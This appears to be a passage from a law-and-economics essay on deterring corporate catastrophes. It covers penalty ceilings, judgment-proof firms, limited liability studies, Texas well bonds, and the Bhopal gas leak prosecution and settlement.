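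The firm may even have a reason to let the harm continue. Suppose an accident has done $600bn of harm, investigators have a 70% chance of tracing it to the firm, and containing it would reveal who caused it. Keeping quiet costs the firm $350bn on average, while containing the accident costs it the full $500bn. Polinsky and Shavell recommend a discount for offenders who report themselves, just large enough to make reporting worthwhile, and they note that early warning of a toxic leak makes it easier to contain. Here, a charge of $340bn would be enough. It would barely weaken the firm's incentive to avoid the accident, and would leave the firm with $160bn that it could still lose in penalties if the harm kept growing.

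A legislature could instead spread the available penalty over the whole range of harm. If the firm paid 5% of any harm it caused, it would owe $25bn for a $500bn disaster and $500bn for a $10tn one, so it would still gain by spending $2bn to stop the first from becoming the second. But the firm could have paid for the $500bn disaster in full. Charging it only $25bn would weaken its reason to avoid such a disaster by 95% and leave the victims largely uncompensated. Polinsky and Shavell make the general point that a schedule rising steeply enough to moderate the worst offenders may set the penalties for lesser offences too low to deter them.

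### The ceiling on prison

Prison gives people something to lose after the money has run out, but a sentence also has a maximum, which creates the same problem. An executive of 55 might expect to live another 30 years. If the law imposed one year for every $10bn of harm, he would reach the maximum at $300bn, which is 3% of the harm the example firm could cause. If the law reserved a life sentence for a $10tn disaster and scaled other sentences in proportion, he would get 18 months for a $500bn disaster.

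Long sentences for lesser offences leave less of the 30 years to deter worse ones. Suppose a false safety filing carries 20 years and inspectors check one filing in ten, so the expected sentence is two years. Shavell's result for specific enforcement seems to support this combination, because it requires fewer inspectors and keeps the expected penalty for the filing well below the one for a catastrophe. But it stops working once inspectors find the false filing, because the executive then faces 20 years for certain and whatever he does next can add at most ten. He might destroy evidence, or keep a dangerous system running in the hope that its profits will pay for his defence. The ten years he still has to lose are also the most distant, so they probably worry him least.

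Inspectors could instead check every filing, with a two-year sentence for a false one. The expected sentence would be the same, and an executive caught filing falsely would still have 28 years to lose. Checking every filing costs more, but not much more if only a few firms have to file. A court can also fine him, but if it takes his whole fortune for a false filing, it cannot threaten him with another fine later. The 2026 bills to imprison AI executives raise the same problem if they attach long prison terms to paperwork offences.

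Dividing penalties into very many levels would cause problems. Bentham warned that people cannot keep many minute provisions in mind, and Beccaria thought a legislator need only mark the principal divisions. A statute with three or four clearly separated levels would probably achieve most of what a continuous scale could.

### Harm that nobody intends

The examples in this literature mostly involve people who mean to break the law. A thief decides whether to take $5 or $5,000, but no company decides to cause a $10tn disaster instead of a $500bn one. This might suggest that losing marginal deterrence matters little for accidents, and that the only real problem is a penalty too small to induce enough care.

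This is true of precautions that change only the probability of an accident. Whether the example firm buys its $10bn precaution depends on how much it would lose in a $10tn disaster. The penalty for a smaller disaster does not affect that decision, so lowering it would not help.

Other decisions affect how large the harm will be, even when nobody intends any. The firm may choose between two projects that are equally likely to go wrong, one of which could do 20 times as much damage. It may install a containment system that leaves the chance of an accident unchanged but limits the damage to $1tn. Once an accident has begun, it must decide whether to stop it. The table compares these decisions for a firm with $500bn in assets, assuming strict liability and certain detection. It leaves out the small saving that comes from having less left to lose after paying for a precaution.

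| Decision | Benefit to society | Saving to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chance of a $10tn accident from 1.0% to 0.2% | $80bn | $4bn |
| Choose a project with a 1% chance of $500bn of harm over one with a 1% chance of $10tn | $95bn | $0 |
| Install containment that limits a $10tn accident to $1tn, at a 1% chance of an accident | $90bn | $0 |
| Stop an accident that has already done $500bn of harm from reaching $10tn | $9.5tn | $0 |

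The firm has a weak incentive to make disasters less likely and none to make them smaller. It would not pay even $1m for containment, and it would choose the more dangerous project for any extra profit. The reply is therefore backwards for precautions that limit the size of a disaster, because a flat penalty distorts them more than it distorts precautions that make a disaster less likely.

Thomas (2015), in *Optimal Marginal Deterrence and Incentives for Precaution*, studied a related case, in which an offender who does a basic harm may also cause an aggravated one, but can spend money or effort on precautions that make the aggravated harm less likely. An arsonist, for example, can check that a building is empty. Thomas found that the fine for the basic harm, even a severe one, should stay below the offender's entire wealth, so that a larger fine for the aggravated harm gives him a reason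 to take precautions. Thomas's offenders have already chosen to do some harm, but the difference between the two penalties matters in the same way to a firm deciding whether to pay for containment.

The reply is weakest once an accident is under way. Whatever managers intended beforehand, they now know the harm is growing and can choose to raise the alarm, shut the system down or say nothing. Bentham's rule about every further part of the mischief applies well here. If an executive already faces life in prison for skipping the precaution, the law cannot threaten him with more for failing to act. If it instead set ten years for skipping the precaution and 30 for also failing to act once the accident began, acting would spare him 20 years. This does not help with a disaster that does all its damage at once, and the shorter sentence for skipping the precaution gives him less reason to buy it.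 How much of the penalty to reserve for failing to act depends on whether an accident would leave enough time to contain it.

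## Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, from 1981

A company's assets limit what fines can do about ordinary corporate crime as well as catastrophes. Coffee (1981) described this limit in *No Soul to Damn*, at a time when most critics of corporate fines simply wanted larger ones. The title comes from Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, who reportedly complained that a corporation had no soul to damn and no body to kick.

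### The deterrence trap

Coffee applied the rule about expected sanctions to a company with $10 million in assets that could gain $1 million from a crime and had an 8% chance of conviction. Deterring the company would take a fine of $12.5 million, but it can lose only the $10 million it owns. An 8% chance of losing $10 million costs it $800,000 on average, which is less than the $1 million gain, so it commits the crime. Coffee called this the deterrence trap.

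A fine can deter a company only if the chance of paying it is at least the gain divided by the company's assets. That minimum is 10% for Coffee's company. It is 2% for the example firm, which saves $10bn by skipping its precaution and owns 50 times that much. Skipping the precaution raises the chance of a ruinous judgment by only 0.8 percentage points, so the firm is in the trap even though it would always be held liable for a catastrophe.

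Coffee believed that corporate crimes often had low odds of conviction, because many victims never learn they were harmed. A customer may not know that a product contains a carcinogen, and it is rarely clear who filled an illegal toxic dump. He thought economists had overlooked this because they had mostly studied price-fixing, which is easier to discover. A cartel often involves dozens of firms and has to admit or drive out every new competitor, while a safety violation can stay inside one company, where the people responsible may not think of it as a crime.

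The gains can also be large, as in Coffee's example of a $50,000 bribe that wins a $50 million defence contract. He expected that in some cases the gain would be $10 million and the chance of conviction below 10%, and thought that few companies, if any, could pay the $100 million fine needed to deter them. Many companies could pay that now, so the fine needed would exceed their means only when the stakes are much higher or conviction is very unlikely.

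Coffee expected a newly convicted company to have trouble borrowing money to pay its fine, because lenders would avoid a company that might soon face lawsuits. Paying in instalments makes the fine worth less unless the court charges interest. Judges may also set fines well below what a company could pay, because a severe fine falls on shareholders who had no part in the offence.

Coffee's main alternative to cash fines was an "equity fine", which a company pays in new shares, so the penalty can draw on the value of future profits as well as on cash. Coffee (2021) still defended the idea and remarked that cash fines seemed mainly to make share prices rise. But an equity fine cannot exceed the value of the whole firm, and Coffee acknowledged in *Crime and the Corporation* that limited liability caps any penalty that shareholders bear.

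He saw no such trap for individuals, since a court can threaten prison once a person's money runs out. But he wanted prosecutors to pursue the company along with its managers, partly because the same evidence can be used against both and each defendant has a reason to implicate the others. He also expected a company with too little to lose to monitor its employees poorly.

Punishing only the firm can fail even when the firm can pay. Coffee described a middle manager who has a 50% chance of dismissal if he obeys the law and misses his profit target. If he breaks the law, his company has a 40% chance of conviction. The company would probably not want to run that risk, but the manager will, because the company's conviction would do him little harm. Coffee concluded that most corporate crime started at the lower and middle levels of management. In the example firm, a $10bn decision would reach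 senior management, but it would depend on risk estimates from engineers and division heads who may have reasons to understate the danger.

### How low assets weaken care

Coffee's company breaks the law on purpose. A careless company can face the same weak incentives, either because nobody traces the harm to it or because it cannot pay. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, pointed out that earlier writers had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" interchangeably for both problems, and proposed separating them. The distinction is useful because a larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, up to the value of the injurer's assets, but cannot make up for a lack of assets.

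In his 1986 article, Shavell studied inability to pay on its own. An injurer in his model has assets y and might cause a larger harm L. He can take care at a cost of x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as he takes more. Society wants to minimise

x + p(x)L

Under strict liability, an injurer who is neutral towards risk minimises

x + p(x)y

because he cannot lose more than he has. Any reduction in the chance of an accident is therefore worth less to him than to society, in the proportion y/L. For the example firm that proportion is 5%.

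The precaution is all or nothing, so under each liability rule a firm buys it only if it has more than a certain amount. Under strict liability that threshold is $1.25tn, as before ($10bn divided by 0.8%). Under negligence, buying the precaution removes the whole 1.0% chance of a judgment, so the threshold is $1tn ($10bn divided by 1.0%). A firm with $1.1tn would buy the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability.

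Shavell let care vary by degrees, which allows a firm to be partly careful. The same is possible here if the $10bn precaution consists of three measures that the firm can buy separately, in this order:

| Measure | Cost | Cut in the chance of the accident | Value to society | Assets at which a firm buys it under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $1bn | 0.4 points | $40bn | $250bn |
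| Independent testing | $3bn | 0.2 points | $20bn | $1.5tn |
| Redesign | $6bn | 0.2 points | $20bn | $3tn |

All three would benefit society by much more than they cost. A firm with less than $250bn would buy none of them. The example firm, with $500bn, would buy the monitoring, because it costs $1bn and saves the firm $2bn. It would skip the testing and the redesign, which together cost $9bn and are worth $40bn to everyone else.

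If courts treat all three measures as due care, the firm must buy them all to escape liability. With assets below $1.5tn, it would rather buy only the monitoring and risk a judgment. Above $1.5tn it buys all three, although under strict liability it would not pay for the redesign until it owned $3tn. Shavell proved that this pattern is general. Under strict liability, care is zero when assets are very low and then rises with them. Under negligence, an injurer takes the same inadequate care as under strict liability until his assets reach a certain level, still below the harm, and then jumps to the efficient amount.

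Low assets also lead firms to take up activities they should avoid, and negligence is worse than strict liability at preventing this. A firm with $1.3tn would buy the all-or-nothing precaution under either rule. The activity would then cost society $30bn, with $10bn for the precaution and $20bn in remaining expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm bears the $10bn and a 0.2% chance of losing its $1.3tn, or $12.6bn in all, so it goes ahead with any business that earns more than that. Under negligence, it bears only the $10bn. Greater wealth would gradually improve the firm's decision under strict liability, correcting it fully at $10tn, but would not improve it under negligence.

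Shavell's model also shows who will insure voluntarily. Like the example firm, an injurer who is neutral towards risk buys no cover. One who dislikes risk buys none until his assets reach a certain level, and then insures in full if the insurer can see how careful he is. If the insurer cannot, the injurer waits until he is richer and even then buys only partial cover. Under negligence, no injurer in the model insures, because taking due care costs him less than insuring his own carelessness. Shavell mentioned oil spills, spoiled food and drugs with side effects as harms that could exhaust the assets of even large enterprises. Unless the law requires insurance against such harms, the companies with the fewest assets are the least likely to buy it.

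### Care paid for with money the firm may lose anyway

To keep his model simple, Shavell treated care as effort that uses up no money, so he left out how spending on precautions reduces what a firm has left to lose. The economist Randolph Beard examined this effect in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990). If an accident would take everything the firm owns, it would also take any money the firm had saved by skimping on care. With a 20% chance of an accident, a dollar spent on care therefore costs the firm only 80 cents on average.

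This discount can make a firm too careful. Suppose a firm has $900,000 and a 50% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and could cut that chance to 41% for $100,000. The precaution would prevent only $90,000 of expected harm, so it is not worth its cost to society. Under strict liability the firm buys it anyway. Without it, the firm keeps $900,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $450,000. With it, the firm keeps $800,000 in 59% of cases, an average of $472,000. Under negligence, a court that set due care correctly would not require the precaution, and the firm would not buy it.

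Shavell's ranking of the two rules can therefore reverse. MacMinn, in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, but less when care takes only effort.

The discount matters most when accidents are likely and the firm can almost pay for them. If the chance of an accident is 1%, a firm takes too much care only if its assets are worth about 99% or more of the harm it might do, and the example firm's assets are worth 5%. For a precaution that costs $10bn, the discount lowers the strict-liability threshold from $1.25tn to about $1.2475tn. The negligence threshold stays at $1tn, because a careful firm never loses its assets and so pays the full cost of its care.

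### Firms that keep their assets small

These models treat a firm's assets as fixed, but owners can choose how much to leave in a hazardous business. If the example firm moved its dangerous project into a subsidiary with $20bn, and courts respected the separation, the precaution would save the group $160m instead of $4bn. The owners in the example could therefore lose at most $500bn, and they may be able to limit their losses to far less.

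In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for this behaviour by studying the number of small firms in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability for slow-developing harms such as occupational disease was growing. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability raised the number of small corporations by about 20%.

The evidence concerns how owners organise firms, not how much care the small firms took or how much harm they did. Other causes may also have favoured small firms in the same industries. The study is still relevant to very large harms, because splitting off a dangerous activity becomes more attractive to owners as the possible judgment grows.

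### Texas drillers and their bonds

An owner must plug an oil or gas well at the end of its life to keep it from polluting nearby land and water. A driller that goes bankrupt can leave an "orphan" well, which the state then has to plug. In 2001 Texas passed a law that made drillers post a bond or similar security, so that another party would pay if they could not. Companies that sell bonds charge more to drillers with weak finances or poor safety records, so drillers that had been leaving their risks to the state now had to pay for them.

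Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to measure how bankruptcy protection had affected the industry. The general bond requirement took effect in March 2002, and each driller had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months and drillers could not change them, so Boomhower could compare drillers that already had bonds with similar ones that did not yet need them. About 60% of the drillers had revenue below roughly $250,000 a year.

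Boomhower found that the requirement raised the share of firms leaving the industry by about five percentage points, from around 11%. In the year it took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of firms left, up from 16.5% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Output at the smaller 80% of firms fell by about 5% when they became subject to the requirement, and there was no similar fall at licence renewals in the three years before or after. The number of orphan wells left by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about three.

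Violations of the regulator's rules fell by about 23%. Violations of the water protection rules fell among small drillers but not among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019). Part of the fall happened because the drillers with the worst records left. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, and some high-cost production stopped.

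These results support both of Shavell's predictions, since the small drillers had been drilling too much and taking too little care. They also show that requiring someone else to guarantee payment can change behaviour quickly. But the remedy was incomplete. *Managing Environmental Liability*, which used data from 13 state agencies, found that 11 of those states required bonds too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. Inside Climate News reported in April 2026 that Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells.

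Two features of the Texas case are missing when a harm exceeds every firm's assets. Larger drillers could take over the small ones' wells and pay for the damage, whereas no firm could pay for $10tn of damage. The companies selling bonds could also judge a driller by its past violations, which happen often enough to be informative. A firm that might cause a $10tn disaster may look safe until it does, because it has no record of such disasters.

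### Parent companies and their subsidiaries' pollution

Small firms in Texas became more exposed to the cost of the harm they caused, but a 1998 Supreme Court decision made some large firms less exposed. The American Superfund law requires the owners and operators of a toxic site to pay for cleaning it up. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator of its subsidiary's site. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Others required the government to pierce the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it runs the polluting facility itself. The ruling protected parent companies in regions where courts had applied the broader rules, and changed little elsewhere.

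*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in the two sets of regions before and after the ruling, using the plants' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency on each toxic chemical they released from 1994 to 2003. The comparison is between plants with the same parent and plants that use the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. Plants without a parent company showed no such increase, so a regional cause, such as a change in the local economy, is unlikely.

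Akey and Appel traced the increase to less care rather than more production. The newly protected plants cut pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15% to 17%, while their output and employment did not measurably change. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries that were already less able to pay, as the judgment-proof theory predicts. Subsidiaries also became more likely to have a poor credit score, though Akey and Appel could not establish that more of them went out of business. Shares of parents with many affected plants rose about 1% in the days after the oral argument, where the justices' questions gave investors a first indication of how they might rule. The shares did not rise further after the decision.

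The increase in pollution was modest, perhaps because other restraints remained. The subsidiaries could still lose their own assets, and a separate federal law still regulated how working plants handled waste. The emissions figures came from the plants themselves, although earlier audits had found little systematic error. The result is good evidence that companies spend less on safety when they have less to lose. It doesn't show how much less a company would spend if it faced a harm 20 times its assets.

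Superfund cases are much smaller than the harms that make imprisonment a serious option. The average clean-up costs $43 million, which many parent companies can pay, so restoring a parent's liability would correct much of the problem that the ruling created. In the example, making the parent liable for its subsidiary would expose the group's whole $500bn, but would only bring the saving from the precaution back up from $160m to $4bn. Some Superfund claims, however, have exceeded what a large company could pay. The government claimed $4.8bn from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6bn from Assarco and $2.1bn from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of each claim.

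Akey and Appel also found that pollution rose mainly at companies whose executives stood to gain from a more volatile share price, as holders of stock options do. An option gains value as the share price rises, but it can't be worth less than zero however far the price falls. Much like a judgment-proof firm, an executive paid largely in options therefore shares in the gains from a risky decision but bears little of the loss if it ends in disaster.

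## Bhopal and the prosecution of Union Carbide's executives, 1984–2023

The gas leak at Bhopal, in central India, is the best-known case of a subsidiary doing more harm than it could pay for. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a storage tank at a plant owned by Union Carbide India Limited (UCIL). Union Carbide Corporation, an American chemical company, was UCIL's majority owner. The wind blew the gas into the huts beside the plant and then into the most crowded parts of the city.

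The harm at Bhopal was more than Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary could pay for, but the parent company could probably have paid several times the $470m it did pay. The victims received so little partly because of where they could sue, how long a trial would have taken and how hard an Indian judgment would have been to enforce in America.

### Counting the victims

The official number of victims rose for 25 years. In 1986 John Keenan, the federal judge in New York who handled the American lawsuits, cited estimates of up to 2,100 deaths and more than 200,000 injuries (*In re Union Carbide Corporation Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India*). When India's Supreme Court approved a settlement in 1989, it assumed about 3,000 deaths, and prosecutors later charged the accused with causing 3,828. In 2010 the Indian government counted 5,295 deaths, 35,455 temporary disabilities and 527,894 minor injuries,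 according to the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. versus M/S. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023). Newspapers gave higher death tolls that year, with more than 15,000 in the Assam Tribune's *7 convicted in Bhopal gas tragedy case* and an estimated 25,000 in Business Standard's *Keshub Mahindra convicted in Bhopal case*.

Part of the rise came from later deaths. The Indian government was still reporting about one death a day in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$470-Million Settlement for Bhopal OKd* (1989). But it is hard to say which later illnesses the gas caused, and the number of minor injuries also depended on policy. In 1989 the Supreme Court had assumed 50,000 minor injuries, less than a tenth of the later count. Union Carbide's lawyers argued that the government had widened the category because it had money to distribute, and the government did pay people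 just for having been in the affected areas that night.

### A New York court and an Indian settlement

Union Carbide owned 50.9% of UCIL. Government-run insurance companies held about 24%, according to Baruch College's *Union Carbide and India* (2013), and thousands of private investors owned the rest. Limited liability protected Union Carbide's other assets unless a judge found that the company had controlled UCIL, according to Multinational Monitor (1987).

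American lawyers filed the first suit four days after the leak. Krishnan (2020), in *Bhopal in the Federal Courts*, counts 145 federal cases, which went to Keenan. The Indian parliament gave its government the exclusive right to represent the victims, and the government also sued in New York. Union Carbide asked Keenan to dismiss everything under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case that another court could hear more conveniently. He agreed in May 1986 because almost all the victims, witnesses and documents were in India, and Indian agencies had licensed and inspected the plant.

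The victims' lawyers had argued that a trial in America would do more to deter companies from moving dangerous work abroad. Keenan replied in a footnote that an Indian court might well award substantial damages, which "would serve an identical deterrent function". He dismissed the case on condition that Union Carbide accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts, pay any judgment that met minimal standards of due process, and hand over evidence under American rules. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 1987 but removed the last two conditions, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987). The court thought the promise to pay unnecessary because New York law already recognised most foreign judgments.

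India had meanwhile sued Union Carbide in Bhopal for about $3.3bn. In December 1987 the district judge ordered the company to deposit Rs 3.5bn while the case continued, and the state's high court cut this to Rs 2.5bn. Both sides appealed, and the Supreme Court encouraged them to negotiate. In February 1989 they settled for $470m, about 14% of the claim, and Union Carbide paid on time. No civil court ever decided who was at fault. The company blamed sabotage by an employee, and the Indian government blamed poor design.

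The Supreme Court said it had accepted so much less than the claim because victims needed money urgently, and a trial and its appeals could have lasted for years. The Court also considered that UCIL's assets in India came to only about Rs 1bn, so India would have had to enforce any larger judgment in America. There, Union Carbide could have objected that India's rule of absolute liability, which differed from American strict liability, denied it due process. In his footnote, Keenan had expected an Indian judgment to deter as well as an American one. That looks weak, because the Indian court settled for less partly out of doubt that American courts would enforce its judgment.

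In 2010 the government asked the Supreme Court to make Union Carbide add to the settlement, because the court had underestimated the number of victims. By 2022 it wanted between Rs 122bn and Rs 140bn, depending on how it allowed for inflation and interest. The court refused in March 2023. It held that a settlement stands unless someone proves fraud, and that the money had been more than enough for every category except minor injuries. In 1991 the court had made the government, and so in effect Indian taxpayers, responsible for any shortfall. It had also told the government to insure about 100,000 people who might fall ill later. The government never bought the insurance, which the court called gross negligence.

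### The settlement per victim

The three categories in the government's petition total 568,644 people, excluding the permanently disabled. Split evenly among them, $470m comes to about $830 each, compared with about $4,500 each for the roughly 100,000 victims the court assumed in 1989.

The court intended to divide the Rs 7.5bn unevenly. It set aside about Rs 5bn for deaths and serious injuries, with up to Rs 400,000 for each of the worst injuries. Subtracting the allowances for injuries from that Rs 5bn leaves about Rs 700m for the dead, or Rs 233,000 (less than $15,000 at the time) for each of 3,000 deaths.

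Victims eventually received more than Rs 30bn, four times the settlement's original value in rupees, because the fund earned interest and the dollar rose against the rupee. Payments averaged about Rs 54,000 for each person in the government's count. Union Carbide paid none of the increase, so the $470m is the sum that matters for deterrence.

### The criminal case

A campaign website's *History of the Criminal Case Outstanding Against Union Carbide* reports that Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman, landed in Bombay on 6 December, days after the leak, with an assurance of safe passage from India's foreign secretary. Police in Bhopal arrested him the next day, along with UCIL's chairman, Keshub Mahindra, and its managing director, Vijay Gokhale. *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others* (2010), from the Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate Bhopal, records the arrest. By most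 accounts, the authorities released Anderson on bail within hours and he soon left India. He never returned to stand trial.

In December 1987 India's Central Bureau of Investigation charged nine men and three companies with offences including culpable homicide, which can carry ten years in prison or more. The settlement of February 1989 ended the criminal cases as well as the civil ones, so Union Carbide's payment temporarily protected its executives from prosecution. Private parties challenged the ending of the criminal cases, and the Supreme Court reversed that part of the settlement in October 1991, allowing the prosecution to resume.

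In September 1996 the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to try the accused for causing death by negligence, which carried a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Prosecutors called 178 witnesses. The defendants tried to shift responsibility up or down the company. Mahindra's lawyers said he was a non-executive chairman with no part in running the plant. The plant's managers blamed its design, which they said came from the American parent, and suggested that a local employee had made a mistake.

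The magistrate, Mohan Tiwari, rejected these defences in June 2010. He found that maintenance had deteriorated, that the plant stored far more methyl isocyanate than it needed, and that safety equipment was out of order on the night of the leak. He convicted seven Indian managers and sentenced each to two years in prison and a fine of Rs 100,000, then about $2,000. An eighth manager had died before the verdict. He fined UCIL Rs 500,000, noting that it could not go to jail. Business Standard reported that all those convicted got bail.

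Tiwari listed Anderson, Union Carbide and its Hong Kong affiliate as absconding, and ordered the court to keep the file until they appeared. Anderson was then 89 and living in the United States, which refused to extradite him. He died in 2014.

### What Union Carbide could have paid

UCIL had assets of Rs 1bn, or about $63m at the settlement's exchange rate, although Multinational Monitor put them at $100m. It could have paid only 2% to 3% of India's claim, so it was judgment-proof, like the thinly funded firms in Shavell's model. If the victims could have collected only from UCIL, the parent's loss would have been limited to its half share, worth at most about $51m. The parent paid nine times that, so limited liability did not confine the loss to the subsidiary.

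Union Carbide was much richer than its Indian subsidiary. It earned $341m in 1984 on sales of $9.5bn (Papers Past, *Union Carbide sets aside $37M for 'costs'*), and analysts expected its insurance to cover about $200m (Los Angeles Times, 1985). In January 1986 GAF, a smaller chemical company, offered $5.5bn for all of Union Carbide's shares (Los Angeles Times, *Carbide in Drastic Bid to Rebuff GAF*, 1986). Investors knew about Bhopal by then, so the share price already reflected what they expected the company to pay.

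| | Amount | Share of India's $3.3bn claim |
|---|---|---|
| UCIL's assets | $63m | 2% |
| Union Carbide's insurance | about $200m | 6% |
| Settlement | $470m | 14% |
| Assets that Union Carbide promised in 1986 to keep available | $3bn | 91% |
| Union Carbide's share buyback of 1986, at its stated value | $3.3bn | 100% |
| GAF's offer for all of Union Carbide's shares | $5.5bn | 167% |

Union Carbide could probably have paid the whole claim, at the cost of more than half of what its shareholders owned. It is less clear that it could have paid for the whole harm, because the $3.3bn claimed was only India's estimate. Indian courts awarded a fraction of American damages, and the earliest lawsuits had claimed tens of billions of dollars. At $1m for each of the 5,295 deaths and nothing for the injuries, damages would have been $5.3bn, almost the entire value of the shares. The harm therefore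 exceeded the subsidiary's means on any valuation, but it would have exceeded the parent's only if courts had valued Indian lives at something like American levels.

Union Carbide could easily afford the settlement. The Los Angeles Times reported that the company would pay with $200m from insurance, $200m in loans and $70m in cash. The $270m that insurers did not cover was less than the company's profit for 1984. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day of the agreement.

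A claim is a starting point for negotiation, so a settlement for 14% of it does not prove that 86% of the harm went uncompensated. But if the claim was a fair measure of the harm, a company that could pay in full but expected to settle for 14% had as little reason to be careful as one whose assets covered only 14% of the harm.

### Money that left the parent

India worried that Union Carbide would no longer have the money to pay damages by the time a court awarded them. To defeat a hostile bid that GAF had begun in December 1985, Union Carbide announced on 2 January 1986 that it would buy back 38.8 million shares, 55% of the total, for a package with a stated value of $85 per share. The total was $3.3bn, the same amount India later claimed. Union Carbide also planned to sell its consumer brands, including Eveready batteries and Glad plastic wrap, and give shareholders everything it received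 above $1.1bn. The likely price was between $2bn and $2.5bn, so shareholders could expect another $0.9bn to $1.4bn.

Of each $85, $20 was cash and the rest was debt securities. The plan more than doubled the company's debt. Shareholders rank behind a company's creditors, including anyone with a judgment against it, but a shareholder who swaps shares for the company's debt becomes a creditor too. If Union Carbide had later gone bankrupt, the victims would have had to share its assets with people who had previously ranked behind them.

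Executives presented the plan as a defence against GAF, which had intended to sell the same consumer brands itself. This was probably the main reason, since the plan came soon after the bid. Anderson stood to receive at least $2.87m if he lost his job after a hostile takeover, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GAF Sweetens Carbide Offer to $74 a Share*, so he was not fighting the bid merely to keep his salary. The Indian government accused the company of selling assets to reduce what it might have to pay, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. Whatever the motive, the sales could have left less money for the victims.

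In July 1986 a member of the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, asked ministers how they would avoid "winning a case against a bankrupt company", according to the house's *Oral Answers* (1986). On 17 November the Bhopal court barred Union Carbide from selling assets. It relaxed the order on 30 November after the company promised to keep $3bn of assets free of other claims, according to a news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education. The promise remained in force until the settlement ended it.

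The court's order came almost 11 months after Union Carbide announced the buyback, but early enough that, when the two sides settled, the company still had to hold assets worth more than six times the settlement. Shareholders had taken out a great deal of money that could have gone to victims, but that does not explain why the settlement was so small. India's weak position in enforcing a judgment and its need to pay victims quickly explain more.

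### Prison for people who can leave

Nobody who ran Union Carbide in America stood trial for Bhopal, and the reason was not a lack of money. Indian courts could seize property in India, but they could not imprison executives who stayed in Connecticut or Florida. Campaigners report in *Bhopal Liabilities not Revealed / Corporate Veil and Possible Trading Fraud Issues* that the courts attached the company's Indian assets when it failed to appear.

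The basic model of fines and imprisonment leaves out that a person who can leave the country may stay away instead of serving his sentence. He will choose whichever is less bad for him, so the threat of prison deters him no more than the prospect of exile would. For the example firm's chief executive, ten years in prison would be as bad as losing $500m. But if he lives abroad and would lose only $2m by never visiting the country again, the threat of prison deters him only as much as the threat of losing $2m, and a 20-year sentence would add nothing.

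Anderson's position was close to this, since he lived in America and lost little by staying out of India. The seven convicted managers had their careers and most of their ties in India, so the punishment fell on them. If the parent company made the decisions that mattered, this distributed deterrence poorly. Tiwari treated it as beyond dispute that Union Carbide had nominated its own directors to UCIL's board and exercised financial, administrative and technical control. The company's witnesses in New York had stressed how tightly the Indian government restricted foreign equipment and consultants. The criminal trial could not settle how much the Americans were to blame, because they did not appear.

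Delay weakened the threat of prison even for the defendants who stayed in India. The verdict came more than 25 years after the leak. If someone discounts the future at 5% a year, a two-year sentence 25 years away deters him about as much as a seven-month sentence starting today. Most of the defendants were old and ill by the time of the verdict, and their lawyers used the delay to ask for leniency.

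The Indian authorities had the most power over Anderson on 7 December 1984, when he was in custody. If they had kept him there or taken his passport, he might have stood trial. But he had come with an assurance of safe passage. Executives who expect arrest will not visit the site of a disaster, even if they could help contain it or speed up relief, so a government may have to choose between getting their help and having a chance to punish them.

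Extradition depends on the government of the country where the executive lives, and usually on his conduct being a crime there too. A threat of prison from that government is much stronger than one from abroad, because he would have to leave his home and probably his job to escape it. But that government must be willing to punish harm done in other countries. Keenan, who was deciding only civil claims, thought that the United States had little interest in safety standards at a plant in India, and a prosecutor might well have agreed. If the example firm's $10tn disaster killed people in many countries, most of their governments could threaten its executives with little more than a travel ban. The governments able to imprison them would be those of the countries where they lived, and those countries may also gain the most from the firm's success.

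## Court errors and uncertain causes, from 1985

The Bhopal prosecution achieved little partly because its most senior defendants stayed away. Even when every defendant appears, a court may mistakenly acquit a careless manager or convict a careful one.

Mistaken acquittals weaken deterrence. Mistaken convictions weaken it too, a point Polinsky and Shavell credit to a 1986 article by the economist Ivan Png. A manager deciding whether to be careful compares his chance of punishment if he is careful with his chance if he isn't. If courts often punish careful people, he gains less by being careful.

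In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a person who is neutral towards risk breaks the law if

g > (1 − εA − εC)pf

Here g is his gain, p is the chance that the authorities investigate him, and f is the fine. The two errors are εA, the chance that a court acquits a guilty person, and εC, the chance that it convicts an innocent one. The same increase in either error lowers the expected fine by the same amount.

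Suppose prosecutors bring every case, courts convict 60% of careless managers and 10% of careful ones, and the sentence is ten years. A careless manager then faces an average of six years in prison and a careful one faces one year, so taking care reduces the expected sentence by five years. The ten-year sentence therefore deters carelessness only as much as a five-year sentence would if courts never erred.

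Doubling the sentence to 20 years would restore the lost deterrence, but it would also double the careful manager's expected sentence to two years, and some careful people would leave the industry. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage useful activities as well as harmful ones, and that a subsidy could in principle offset this. A company could offer higher pay for the risk, but this might attract the people who worry least about prison.

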